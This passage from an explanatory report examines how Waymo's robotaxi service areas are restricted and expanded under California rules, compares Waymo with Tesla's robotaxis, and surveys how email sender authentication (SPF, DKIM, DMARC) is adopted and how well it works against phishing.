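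Waymo restricted freeway driving in April, May and November. Twice it made changes it considered sufficient and lifted the restriction, and its cars then entered work zones again. The failures were not identical, and the June software may well have prevented many others. Still, the sequence is a reason to be cautious about widening the approved area as soon as a repair is finished.

The DMV now has to decide what evidence would justify lifting its restriction. Potter reports that the agency wants proof that the driverless system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has set no timetable. Driverless cars no longer encounter freeway closures, so Waymo has to rely on simulation and drives with a specialist behind the wheel for evidence. If the specialist takes over, engineers can rerun the scene in simulation from that moment. Real closures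 recorded this way would be more convincing than invented ones because nobody would have to guess how crews set out their cones.

### What the cases leave uncounted

None of these reports gives a failure rate, because nobody has published how many school buses, flooded roads or closed lanes the cars handled correctly. Nineteen violations in Austin would be about 1 percent of a hypothetical 2,000 encounters with stopped buses, but only about 0.01 percent of 200,000, and those rates would justify very different responses. The power cut comes closest to having a rate, since the cars crossed more than 7,000 signals, but there is no matching count of cars that got stuck.

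The number of known cases also depends on who was watching for them. The bus on East Oltorf Street had cameras on its stop arms to record drivers who failed to stop. A district with these cameras will find violations that a district without them misses, so we can't conclude from the 19 cases in Austin and six in Atlanta that Waymo drove worse in Austin. A video of a robotaxi dodging the police also spreads widely, while nobody has a reason to film one waiting correctly behind a traffic break.

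Waymo usually responds to these cases by citing its overall record. After the school-bus incidents, it said it had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). After the freeway restriction, it cited its record on serious crashes and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" that had injured nobody near Burlingame. This is a fair answer to anyone who argues from a few videos that robotaxis are more dangerous than human drivers, because one collision and a car lost in a creek do not outweigh a large measured reduction in injuries.

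Waymo's comparison with human drivers is a weaker answer to the DMV. It leaves out freeways, so it cannot show how safe the cars are there. It also counts crashes, so a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds safe miles to the record, even though the workers may have been out of its path by luck. Nobody could say how likely the next closed-lane incident was to kill someone, but eleven in under six weeks, after a repair meant to prevent them, showed that the problem remained.

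## Deployment records: why robotaxi areas grow and what limits cost riders

In the year after November 2025, Waymo twice took its cars off freeways, but it also expanded to ten more cities, double the number it had opened in the previous five years. It began offering driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and had reached five cities by November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. A year later it operated in 15, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

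### From five cities to fifteen

Waymo's growth is best documented in California, where two state agencies must approve it. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a robotaxi company may charge passengers, and the DMV decides where and in what conditions the cars may drive. The approvals in this table come mainly from CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), its decision on the latest expansion.

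| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Waymo opens driverless rides to the public in Phoenix |
| August 2023 | CPUC approves paid driverless rides in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County |
| March 2024 | CPUC approves parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula |
| May 2025 | CPUC approves San José and further parts of the Peninsula |
| November 2025 | DMV approves the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California; Waymo starts freeway rides |
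| August 2026 | CPUC approves passenger service in the area that the DMV added |
| September 2026 | Waymo opens Denver, San Diego and Tampa |
| October 2026 | Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles in five existing markets |

In the three cities added in September, Waymo first admitted riders gradually from a list of tens of thousands who had signed up (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). On October 14, it opened service in San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio to anyone with the app, and the San Antonio service included the airport (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

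Waymo keeps its exact fleet sizes private, but the blog post *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (The Last Driver License Holder, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's breakdown for September. It lists at least 3,800 cars, and the service areas add up to about 1,600 square miles. Phoenix had 350 square miles, the San Francisco area more than 330, and most of the newer cities 50 or 60. The October additions described in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) enlarged the total by about a sixth. They extended the Los Angeles service down the coast to Torrance and the San Diego service north to La Jolla.

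### Who draws the boundary

In California, the company proposes the boundary and the state approves it. The California DMV's 2026 rules, *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, require an applicant to define the car's operational design domain and certify that the car cannot drive itself outside that domain. The company must also name the weather and other conditions the car cannot handle reliably, and explain how the car will recognise bad weather.

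A company then needs a new approval to widen the boundary. It has to apply before it adds an area or a type of road, raises the cars' top speed by more than 15 mph, changes the hours of service, or removes a restricted condition from its permit. It must update its safety case, a structured argument that the cars are safe, and for ordinary cars drive at least 25,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain. The rules do not require approval to shrink the area, so Waymo could restrict its own service within a day of an incident.

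The mileage requirement is a weak test on its own. Waymo's cars average roughly 1,000 miles a week each, so 25 of them could meet it in a week. If they had no failures, the company could be 95 percent confident only that failures happen less often than about once every 8,300 miles. Most of the evidence about rarer failures has to come from the safety case.

The permitted area is much larger than the area where people can get a ride. When Waymo won its latest approval, it said it would not launch everywhere at once (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The nine Bay Area counties cover about 7,000 square miles of land, and Waymo served around 5 percent of that in September. Hubbard notes that the area in Waymo's reports to the CPUC grew from 1,796 census tracts in five counties to 6,298 in 18, but calls this a statement of intent. The reports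 do not publicly show how many trips took place in each tract.

Cities and counties have almost no say in where robotaxis operate. The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System objected to the expansion because stalled robotaxis could block its buses and trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut as an example. It also argued that local governments should help make these decisions. CPUC staff ruled both points outside their review because the DMV handles road safety and the commission had already declined to give cities a veto.

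Local emergency officials can declare a temporary no-go zone during an incident, and a robotaxi company must within two minutes instruct its cars to leave or avoid the zone. This lets operators keep their cars away from a fire or burst water main that a map made in advance could not show, provided that an official knows about it and sends the message.

California's DMV can also narrow a company's permit with limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather, according to its April announcement of the rules, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The agency normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did on November 11 over Waymo's freeway driving. That order covers both paid service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways,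 Including LA* (2026). A company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force while it waits. To get the restriction lifted, the company must submit data describing how it fixed the problem, though the rules do not specify how much data is enough.

A targeted restriction disrupts service for riders much less than a suspension. Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week in California in September. Suspending its permit would have stopped all of them, while the freeway order left surface-street rides available.

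### What a closed freeway costs a rider

The flood and freeway pauses of May 2026 affected riders differently. During the flood pause, people in the paused cities could not get a Waymo at all. The four cities SFist named had about 400 of Waymo's cars in September, roughly a tenth of the fleet.

The freeway pause left most trips possible but made some of them slower. SFist warned readers that no Waymo would take a freeway to San Francisco's airport over the holiday weekend. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that surface streets stayed open. If an airport is 12 miles away, the trip takes 18 minutes by freeway at an average of 40 mph, and 36 minutes on city streets at 20 mph. Coverage does not reflect the extra time. The car is also busy for twice as long, so another rider may wait longer.

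Hubbard's figures for California are the best measure of how the pause affected the number of rides. Waymo provided 330,400 rides a week there in April, about 315,000 in June and about 288,000 on average in July and August, before the September record. Freeway rides began to return on July 29, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

The pause may well have caused some of the decline, but the timing fits only loosely. Waymo lost about 5 percent of its April rides in June, when freeways were closed all month, and about 13 percent in July and August, although freeway access was returning in August. A summer dip in demand could explain part of this. Average trip length rose from 3.93 miles in the second quarter to 4.25 in the third, which fits the return of freeways, but Hubbard thinks a larger service area and airport trips may also have contributed. Comparing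 California with cities that never had freeway rides would help, but CPUC's data cover only California. Nobody has published how many people saw a long journey time and booked something else.

A lost trip also affects some people more than others. Someone with a car can drive to the airport instead. Those who wrote to CPUC in support of the expansion included the National Federation of the Blind of California and a San Diego foundation for older people, whose members may have fewer alternatives.

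Waymo still limits where and when it carries riders. In November it again stopped freeway rides in every market that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Those were five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), and the other eight had no freeway rides. Waymo also suspends service in severe weather and has yet to open much of the area that California approved.

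### Why the boundary keeps moving outwards

In May, SFist reported that Waymo planned to provide a million paid rides a week by the end of 2026. In November, it was providing a little over half a million. With about 4,000 cars, that is around 18 rides per car per day, and at the same rate a million rides a week would take about 8,000 cars. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports that Waymo wants 8,000 cars by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo has also arranged $5 billion in debt financing to pay for expansion.

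Waymo needs enough territory to find passengers for its growing fleet. In September, it had about 2.4 cars per square mile across all its cities. At that density, 20,000 cars would need more than 8,000 square miles. Waymo could run more cars per square mile, as it does in Los Angeles, but only if demand keeps up. In the third quarter, its cars drove 18 percent more miles in California than in the second quarter but provided 3 percent fewer rides, and the share of miles driven without a passenger rose from 41.1 to 47.9 percent. Hubbard's possible explanations include the fleet growing faster than demand and cars preparing for new territory.

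Each extension exposes the cars to conditions they rarely or never met in the old area. In San Antonio, where driverless operation began in February 2026, they encountered flooded roads by April, and on freeways they encountered construction closures. Denver has snowy winters, unlike the five cities in Waymo's crash comparison, and San Diego has trolley tracks. In the error bound, a new city can make the ratio B very large for some inputs, even if the average street looks much like one in Phoenix.

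Waymo prepares for this with closed-course trials and phased testing on public roads, as Paoletto describes. So far, the California totals have not worsened. Waymo reported 201 collisions of any severity in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which CPUC has published such figures. Its cars received remote help about 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. But CPUC approved the larger area only in mid-August and San Diego opened in September, so most of those miles were probably in familiar territory, and the figures for 2027 will be a better test.

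Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that an expanding service has to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers. One reason is that a larger fleet has more failures at the same rate per mile. With 20,000 cars instead of 4,000, Waymo would need a failure rate 80 percent lower to have the same number of failures.

### Tesla's general driver

Tesla has argued for a different approach, in which a car drives using camera images and needs no detailed local map. Such a car should be able to drive on an unfamiliar street as a human driver does. The company trains its software on recordings from customers' cars, which drive in far more places than any robotaxi fleet.

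There is a good case for robotaxis that don't need detailed maps. Waymo's service area in September was 1,600 square miles, about 0.05 percent of the land area of the United States. Many people live there, but most Americans could not use the service. A company that didn't need detailed maps could open new areas more cheaply and wouldn't have to keep the maps current. Waymo's failures also support part of the argument, because they happened on roads it had mapped and were usually caused by what was happening there that day. If a car has to handle such events from its own sensors anyway, broad driving experience may be worth more than a detailed map.

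However, Tesla's robotaxis still operate inside boundaries. San Antonio became the service's eighth city in November, with a zone of about 274 square miles compared with 59 for Waymo, according to *Tesla Robotaxi startet in San Antonio* (Schock, 2026), an AI-assisted summary of an Electrek report. The summary adds that riders in other Texas cities could often book trips in only part of the advertised zone. In Houston, the map included downtown locations that Tesla would not serve, and the app quoted 40 minutes for a two-block trip, according to *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’* (Lambert, 2026).

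A large zone may offer few rides partly because few cars serve it. Lambert's *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (2026) counts 34 Teslas for the whole Houston zone. The Waymo figures in this table are rounded minimums from September, and the Tesla figures are from late October.

| Service | Area (square miles) | Cars | Cars per 100 square miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Los Angeles | 120 | 900 | 750 |
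| Waymo, San Francisco area | 330 | 1,200 | 364 |
| Waymo, Phoenix | 350 | 500 | 143 |
| Waymo, Houston | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Tesla, Houston | about 250 | 34 | 14 |

Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than a million miles without a human supervisor in the car by September 3, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). On December 2, the company announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether this included supervised driving or testing. Kothari puts the fleet at more than 1,300 vehicles, mostly in Texas and Florida, which restrict robotaxis less than other states do. Tesla is also expanding its Austin zone to the northern suburbs and planned to start service with its two-seat Cybercab in Miami on December 10.

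Tesla's boundaries are consistent with its argument that its cars don't need detailed maps. A company can do without those maps and still limit its cars to places where it has tested them and has staff to recover them. Tesla's large opening zones fit its claim that a general driver makes new territory cheap to add, but they don't show that the car drives well there. A general driver has not yet allowed Tesla to operate without a boundary, and it would need one in California anyway, since the DMV requires every applicant to define an operating domain.

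Waymo went from five cities to 15 in a year while mapping each one, which is evidence against another objection, that a company that maps every city will expand too slowly. But neither company has published a comparison of its cars with and without a detailed map.

Tesla may already have driven enough miles for a useful safety comparison. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's cars there have 0.52. Over 10 million unsupervised miles on similar streets, a fleet as safe as human drivers would have about 33 injury crashes, and one as safe as Waymo's would have about five. Random variation would be very unlikely to obscure a difference that large. But researchers would need Tesla to disclose how many of its 10 million miles were unsupervised, where its cars drove them, and how many people were hurt.

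## Internet-wide measurement: email sender authentication

The owner of each email domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes the rules for verifying its mail where any computer can read them, whereas Waymo and Tesla decide how much to publish about their boundaries. Researchers can therefore examine millions of domains in one scan. They can see how well sender checks work when each owner has to set them up separately, and how much the checks help keep out harmful mail.

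### Why anyone can name any sender

Email servers deliver messages to one another using SMTP, a protocol from 1982. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) explains that SMTP's designers included no way to verify who sent a message. The sending server states a return address, and the message has a From line, which most email programs display. The sender can put any address in either place.

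*Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email* (Kitterman, 2014) describes this freedom as desirable in some circumstances but a major obstacle to reducing spam, or unsolicited bulk email. For example, a dentist may want a booking company to send reminders in the practice's name, but a stranger can use the same freedom to email the dentist's patients while posing as their bank. This forgery, called spoofing, is common in phishing, where an attacker tricks people into giving away passwords, money or other valuable information.

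### One message through SPF, DKIM and DMARC

Engineers have added three checks to the old protocol. Suppose a bank that owns the domain example.com emails an alert to a customer. The From line shows alerts@example.com, the return address is bounces@example.com, and the message arrives from a server at the internet address 192.0.2.20.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) tests whether that server may send mail for the domain in the return address. The customer's mail server looks up the domain's SPF record, a line of text in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domains. Kitterman gives this sample record:

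`v=spf1 +mx a:colo.example.com/28 -all`

- `v=spf1` identifies the line as an SPF record, version 1.
- `+mx` authorises the servers that receive the domain's incoming mail. The plus sign means "pass" and is optional.
- `a:colo.example.com/28` authorises the machine called colo.example.com and its neighbours. The receiving server compares only the first 28 of the 32 bits in each address, so this term covers a block of 16 addresses.
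- `-all` matches every other address, and the minus sign means "fail".

The receiving server reads the terms from left to right and stops at the first match. If colo.example.com is at 192.0.2.16, its block runs up to 192.0.2.31, and the bank's alert passes. Mail from a server outside the list reaches the last term and fails. Owners who are less sure of their list can end it with `~all`, which means other servers are probably not authorised, or `?all`, which leaves open whether they are.

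SPF doesn't check the From line, so an attacker can register a domain, authorise a server to send mail for it, and pass SPF with a bank's address in the From line.

The second check, DKIM, uses a signature. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes it as a way for a domain's owner to claim some responsibility for a message. The bank's server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the body and some of the header lines, then attaches it along with the name of the signing domain. The receiving server checks the signature with the matching public key, which it gets from that domain's DNS records. If anyone has changed a signed part of the message, the check fails. But the signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the From line, so an attacker can attach a valid signature from another domain. A missing signature is only weak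 evidence of forgery, because many honest senders don't use DKIM.

DMARC connects these results to the address that the customer sees. A message passes if the domain in its From line matches one that either SPF or DKIM has verified. Under the usual "relaxed" setting, news.example.com matches example.com because the same organisation controls both. The domain's owner also publishes a policy for messages that fail. With `none`, the owner expresses no preference. With `quarantine`, the owner asks receivers to treat the message as suspicious, and with `reject`, to refuse it. Owners can also request reports on mail that uses their domain.

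The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, replaced the 2015 DMARC specification on May 20, 2026. The change also moved DMARC onto the IETF's formal standards track (*IETF publishes updated DMARC specification*, 2026). The core document, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), states that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name, not that the message is safe or wanted.

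The table shows how five messages fare if every domain involved has set up all three checks.

| Message | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's own alert | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Forgery with the bank's address in the From line | Pass, for the attacker's domain | Pass, for the attacker's domain | Fail |
| Fraud from a domain that looks like the bank's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The bank's alert, forwarded by a university alumni address | Fail | Pass | Pass |
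| A bank employee's post to a mailing list that adds a footer | Pass, for the list's domain | Fail | Fail |

DMARC catches the forgery, which SPF and DKIM alone would have let through. The lookalike domain is a false acceptance for anyone trying to keep out fraud, although DMARC has worked as designed. Herr and Levine exclude lookalike domains and misleading display names from the problems it addresses. The mailing-list post is a false refusal if the receiver acts on the DMARC failure.

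### What the scans found

Czybik and colleagues collected the records of 12.8 million domains between January and May 2023, starting from lists of popular websites. They found SPF on 56.5 percent. Among the top million domains, SPF had risen from 36.7 percent in a comparable 2014 scan to 60.2 percent, and DMARC from 0.5 to 22.6 percent. Many domains have no email service, so these figures understate how much mail the checks cover. Of the top-million domains set up to receive mail, 79.3 percent had SPF.

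About 2.9 percent of the SPF records contained errors that could stop them from working. The most common was a reference to another domain whose record was missing or unusable. This is dangerous if the other domain no longer exists, because an attacker could register it and authorise new servers. More than 4,000 records used `ipv4` where the standard requires `ip4`, and nearly 14,000 referred back to themselves, creating a loop. Another 5.9 percent of records had no restrictive final term, so an unlisted server would not fail the check.

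Many records without errors were very broad. Of the domains with SPF, 34.7 percent authorised more than 100,000 addresses, while about a third authorised fewer than 20. Most of the long lists came from large email providers. A company that uses Microsoft's email service, for example, typically adds a term that authorises all 491,520 addresses on Microsoft's list. Google's list had 328,960 addresses.

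A long list isn't dangerous in itself if the provider prevents one customer from sending mail as another. To test whether providers do this, Czybik and colleagues rented web space from five hosting companies for about 30 euros and sent themselves forged messages. At four of the five, they could pass SPF in the name of other domains, 26,095 in total, including those of banks, political parties and health insurers. One company's list contained 177,168 addresses and accounted for most of those domains. The other three that allowed forgery listed only about 500 to 3,100 addresses, so the number of authorised addresses is only a rough guide to the risk. The forgeries could also have passed DMARC, which accepts a matching SPF result without a DKIM signature.

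The researchers sent 111,951 emails to the operators of domains with errors. Two weeks later, the number of errors had fallen by 3.3 percent.

A more recent study, by Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, in *From Matrix to Metrics*, checked the DMARC records of 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025. It considered both whether a domain had a record and what the record asked receivers to do. These are the results for April 1:

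| DMARC record | Domains | Requested treatment of forged mail |
|---|---|---|
| None found | 44,414 | None |
| Invalid | 625 | None that receivers can rely on |
| No enforcement | 28,133 | No special treatment, at least for some addresses |
| Partial enforcement | 983 | Suspicion for only a share of messages |
| Quarantine | 11,163 | Suspicion for all messages |
| Reject | 14,682 | Refusal of all messages |

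More than half of the domains had a valid record, but only about a quarter consistently asked receivers to quarantine or reject forgeries. Under partial enforcement, an owner could ask receivers to apply the policy to, say, half of the failing messages. That would reduce the number of forgeries delivered on average but would hardly stop an attacker, who could send twice as many. The 2026 standard removed this percentage setting.

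By December, the share of domains with a record had risen from 55.6 to 58.4 percent. The usual advice is to start with `none`, study the reports, fix any problems and then move to a stricter policy. Of the 19,625 domains receiving reports without enforcement in April, about 11 percent had moved to full enforcement with reports by December. Many owners may therefore be staying at `none`.

The top 100,000 domains are not typical, because popular sites adopt these checks more often. Länge and colleagues also cite a 2025 scan of the top million domains. It found DMARC on about half of them, more than twice the share in 2023, but enforcement on fewer than 20 percent.

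### Google's sender rules

Pressure from large email providers probably caused some of this growth. In 2022, Google began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses. Kumaran (2023) reported in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users had since fallen by 75 percent.

Google then set stricter rules for bulk senders, which it defines as those sending about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Since February 2024, these senders have had to use both SPF and DKIM, match the From line to at least one of them, and publish a DMARC record. They must also keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.3 percent. Yahoo introduced similar authentication rules in 2024, and Microsoft followed in May 2025. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, Gmail tightened enforcement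 in November 2025 and may now temporarily or permanently reject messages that break the rules.

According to figures widely attributed to Google, unauthenticated mail fell by 65 percent after the 2024 rules, or 265 billion fewer messages in a year. Such figures measure compliance better than harm prevented, because unauthenticated mail can decline when honest senders set up their records, when Gmail refuses forgeries, or when spammers authenticate their own domains. Kumaran credits the first rule with helping to block billions of malicious messages, but doesn't say how many legitimate messages Gmail also refused.

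The rules may also help explain why so many DMARC records request no action, since Google accepts a policy of `none`. In the April 2025 scan, 8,508 domains had neither enforcement nor an address for reports, so their owners met the requirement to publish a record but learned nothing from it. A receiver can still use such a record to verify which messages the owner authorised.

### How a DMARC result changes the odds of phishing

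To see how much it helps a filter to know only whether a message passed DMARC, one needs the pass rates for both harmful and harmless mail. Luo, Young and colleagues (2024) measured both with Barracuda Networks, an email security company, in *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails*. They examined mail that had reached employees' accounts at thousands of organisations. In January 2020, 10.4 percent of the 218,079 phishing messages passed DMARC, compared with 30.0 percent of the about 2 billion clean ones.

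| Messages | Phishing | Clean | Phishing per 10,000 clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 218,079 | 2 billion | 1.1 |
| Passed DMARC | about 22,700 | 600 million | 0.4 |
| Did not pass | about 195,400 | 1.4 billion | 1.4 |

A pass reduced the odds that a message was phishing to about a third of what they were before the check, while the lack of a pass raised them by only 28 percent. An organisation that rejected every message without a pass would have stopped 90 percent of this phishing, but it would have kept only 30 percent of its legitimate mail and rejected about 7,000 legitimate messages for each phishing message it stopped.

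Requiring both SPF and DKIM to pass would not have helped separate phishing from clean messages, because 10.0 percent of clean messages and 10.1 percent of phishing messages passed both. Authentication results were the least important features in the phishing detector that Luo and colleagues built.

The sample probably makes DMARC look weaker than it was. It contains only delivered mail, and about three-quarters of the organisations had another filter in front of their accounts. The phishing total therefore omits forgeries that those filters or Microsoft's servers rejected for failing DMARC. The filters may also have lowered the pass rate for clean mail, because SPF checks the last server to send a message, which is the filter when it forwards mail. Barracuda's software labelled only phishing that contained links, so some of the "clean" mail was probably phishing without links.

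The age of the data matters even more. "Did not pass" includes mail from domains with no DMARC record, and most domains had none in 2020. As honest senders adopt DMARC, mail that does not pass becomes more suspicious, but attackers can adopt it too. The last two rows of this table use invented pass rates with the same numbers of messages.

| Situation | Clean mail that passes | Phishing that passes | Phishing per 10,000 clean, after a pass | Without a pass |
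|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 30% | 10.4% | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Only honest senders adopt DMARC | 95% | 10.4% | 0.1 | 19.5 |
| Attackers adopt it as well | 95% | 80% | 0.9 | 4.4 |

In the second row, DMARC is a powerful filter. In the third, the lack of a pass is still a useful warning, but a pass hardly changes the odds that a message is phishing, and most phishing messages pass. Which row is closer to today's mail depends on how many attackers have switched from forging other people's domains to sending from their own.

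### Verified senders and reputation

Authenticated mail can still contain planted instructions for an AI agent, because authentication verifies who sent a message and an attacker can be a verified sender. Some attackers use their own domains. Others take over a real account, so their mail comes from the right server with a valid signature. Kitterman notes that SPF authorises servers for a whole domain and generally can't tell one user of a server from another.

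The main reply to this objection is that verified names make other defences work better. Authentication lets receivers track how each domain behaves and block domains without punishing their owners for mail that strangers forged. Herr and Levine explain that a receiver can base a domain's reputation only on messages that pass authentication. Kitterman expected domain reputations to be more accurate than those of IP addresses, since organisations tend to keep their domains for longer. Google's limit on spam reports relies on the same idea, because a complaint rate means little unless Google knows whose mail people are complaining about.

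Identifying senders more precisely than by network would help organisations block phishing. In Luo and colleagues' data, about 31 percent of the phishing came from networks owned by Amazon and Microsoft, which also sent around 60 percent of the clean mail. Most organisations couldn't block those networks without losing too much legitimate mail, but they could block a single verified domain that uses them.

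The same data also show the limits of reputation. Networks where at least 2 percent of the mail was phishing sent about 40 percent of all the phishing. Of the 132 such networks in the three months studied, only nine met that threshold in every month. By the time a receiver has identified a bad network, the attackers have often switched to another. A detector that kept updating its record of each network still helped, finding 3 to 5 percent more attacks than Barracuda's existing detectors had.

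Attackers can also change domains. Suppose a receiver needs 1,000 messages to judge a domain. It can judge a bank accurately, but it will never get enough messages from an attacker who moves to a new domain after 900. If it distrusts every new domain instead, less mail gets through from the attacker, but also from legitimate new senders, such as a bakery sending its first newsletter.

Verified identity is most useful when the receiver already knows whom to expect. The heating repair firm described earlier could accept email bookings only from verified addresses in its customer records. That would exclude strangers with new domains, and the remaining risks would be stolen accounts and dishonest customers. A public inbox can't do this because it exists partly to receive mail from strangers.

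### Forwarding, mailing lists and lost mail

Authentication can break decades-old uses of email, such as forwarding. A graduate may give their bank a university alumni address that forwards everything to a personal account. The bank's alerts then arrive from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's SPF list. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, so Herr and Levine require domains with a `reject` policy to sign their mail.

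Mailing lists cause more trouble, because they often add a footer to the message or a label to the subject line, which can invalidate the signature. If the author's domain has a policy of `reject`, subscribers' mail servers may refuse the message. The list software may then treat the subscribers' addresses as invalid and remove them from the list.

List operators responded by changing the From line. Some replace the author's address with the list's own, while others rewrite it so that bob@example.com becomes bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes DMARC, but the From line no longer shows the author's real address, which DMARC was meant to protect. Herr and Levine call these workarounds far from ideal but firmly established.

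Engineers have tried for a decade to find something better. Google requires forwarded and mailing-list messages to include headers from a system called ARC, which preserves the results of earlier checks. But according to Herr and Levine, neither ARC nor any alternative is widely used. The IETF's draft of a new version of DKIM, *DKIM2 Signatures* (2026), would let each organisation that handles a message record its role under its own domain name.

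Experts disagree about how strict domain owners should be. Länge and colleagues recommend that every domain eventually use `reject`. Herr and Levine advise against it for domains whose users might post to mailing lists, and forbid receivers to refuse a message solely because of that policy. They concede that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and that their advice is unlikely to change this. Using `reject` protects customers with little downside when a domain sends only signed bank alerts, but it could do more harm than good at a university whose staff use many mailing lists. Some domains in the scans may therefore have good reasons for choosing a weaker policy.

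Small senders have less expertise and often depend on their provider's advice. Czybik and colleagues found 68,347 domains using an SPF entry recommended by the hosting company Bluehost that required 14 DNS lookups, although the standard allows only ten. Mail could still pass if the receiver found a match within ten lookups, but otherwise it could fail SPF even though the customer had followed Bluehost's instructions. Google's bulk rules can also affect organisations that rarely send much mail. If a charity emails about 5,000 Gmail users just once, for an annual appeal, Google permanently classifies it as a bulk sender.

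Nobody has published a count of the legitimate mail lost to these checks. A server that rejects a message normally returns an error, which gives the sender a chance to fix the problem, but a message in a spam folder may go unnoticed by both sides. DMARC reports are meant to show domain owners these losses, but in April 2025, 3,404 of the top 100,000 domains had policies requesting that failing mail be quarantined or rejected and listed no address for reports. Reports also omit messages that a server rejects on the SPF result before receiving the From line.

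### Gates's forecast

In January 2004, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, predicted at the World Economic Forum in Davos that spam would be solved within two years. The remedies under discussion included making unknown senders solve a puzzle or risk a small payment. Microsoft also proposed its own system for verifying senders that year.

The forecast was clearly wrong about the amount of spam, since Gmail alone was blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023. It was less wrong about what people see, because Google says it stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. Together, those figures imply that at most about 15 million unwanted messages get through each day, or about one every five or six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users. Many users would find this hard to believe, and Google can only count the spam it recognises.

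Much of the improvement came from better filters. Wen (2024) wrote in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail users reported 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the holiday season than a year earlier, despite a surge in email traffic. Wen attributed the drop to new security features and described several AI models, including a language model that blocked 20 percent more spam than before. The bulk-sender rules also took effect that year, so we can't tell how much of the 35 percent drop came from better filters and how much from stricter checks on senders.
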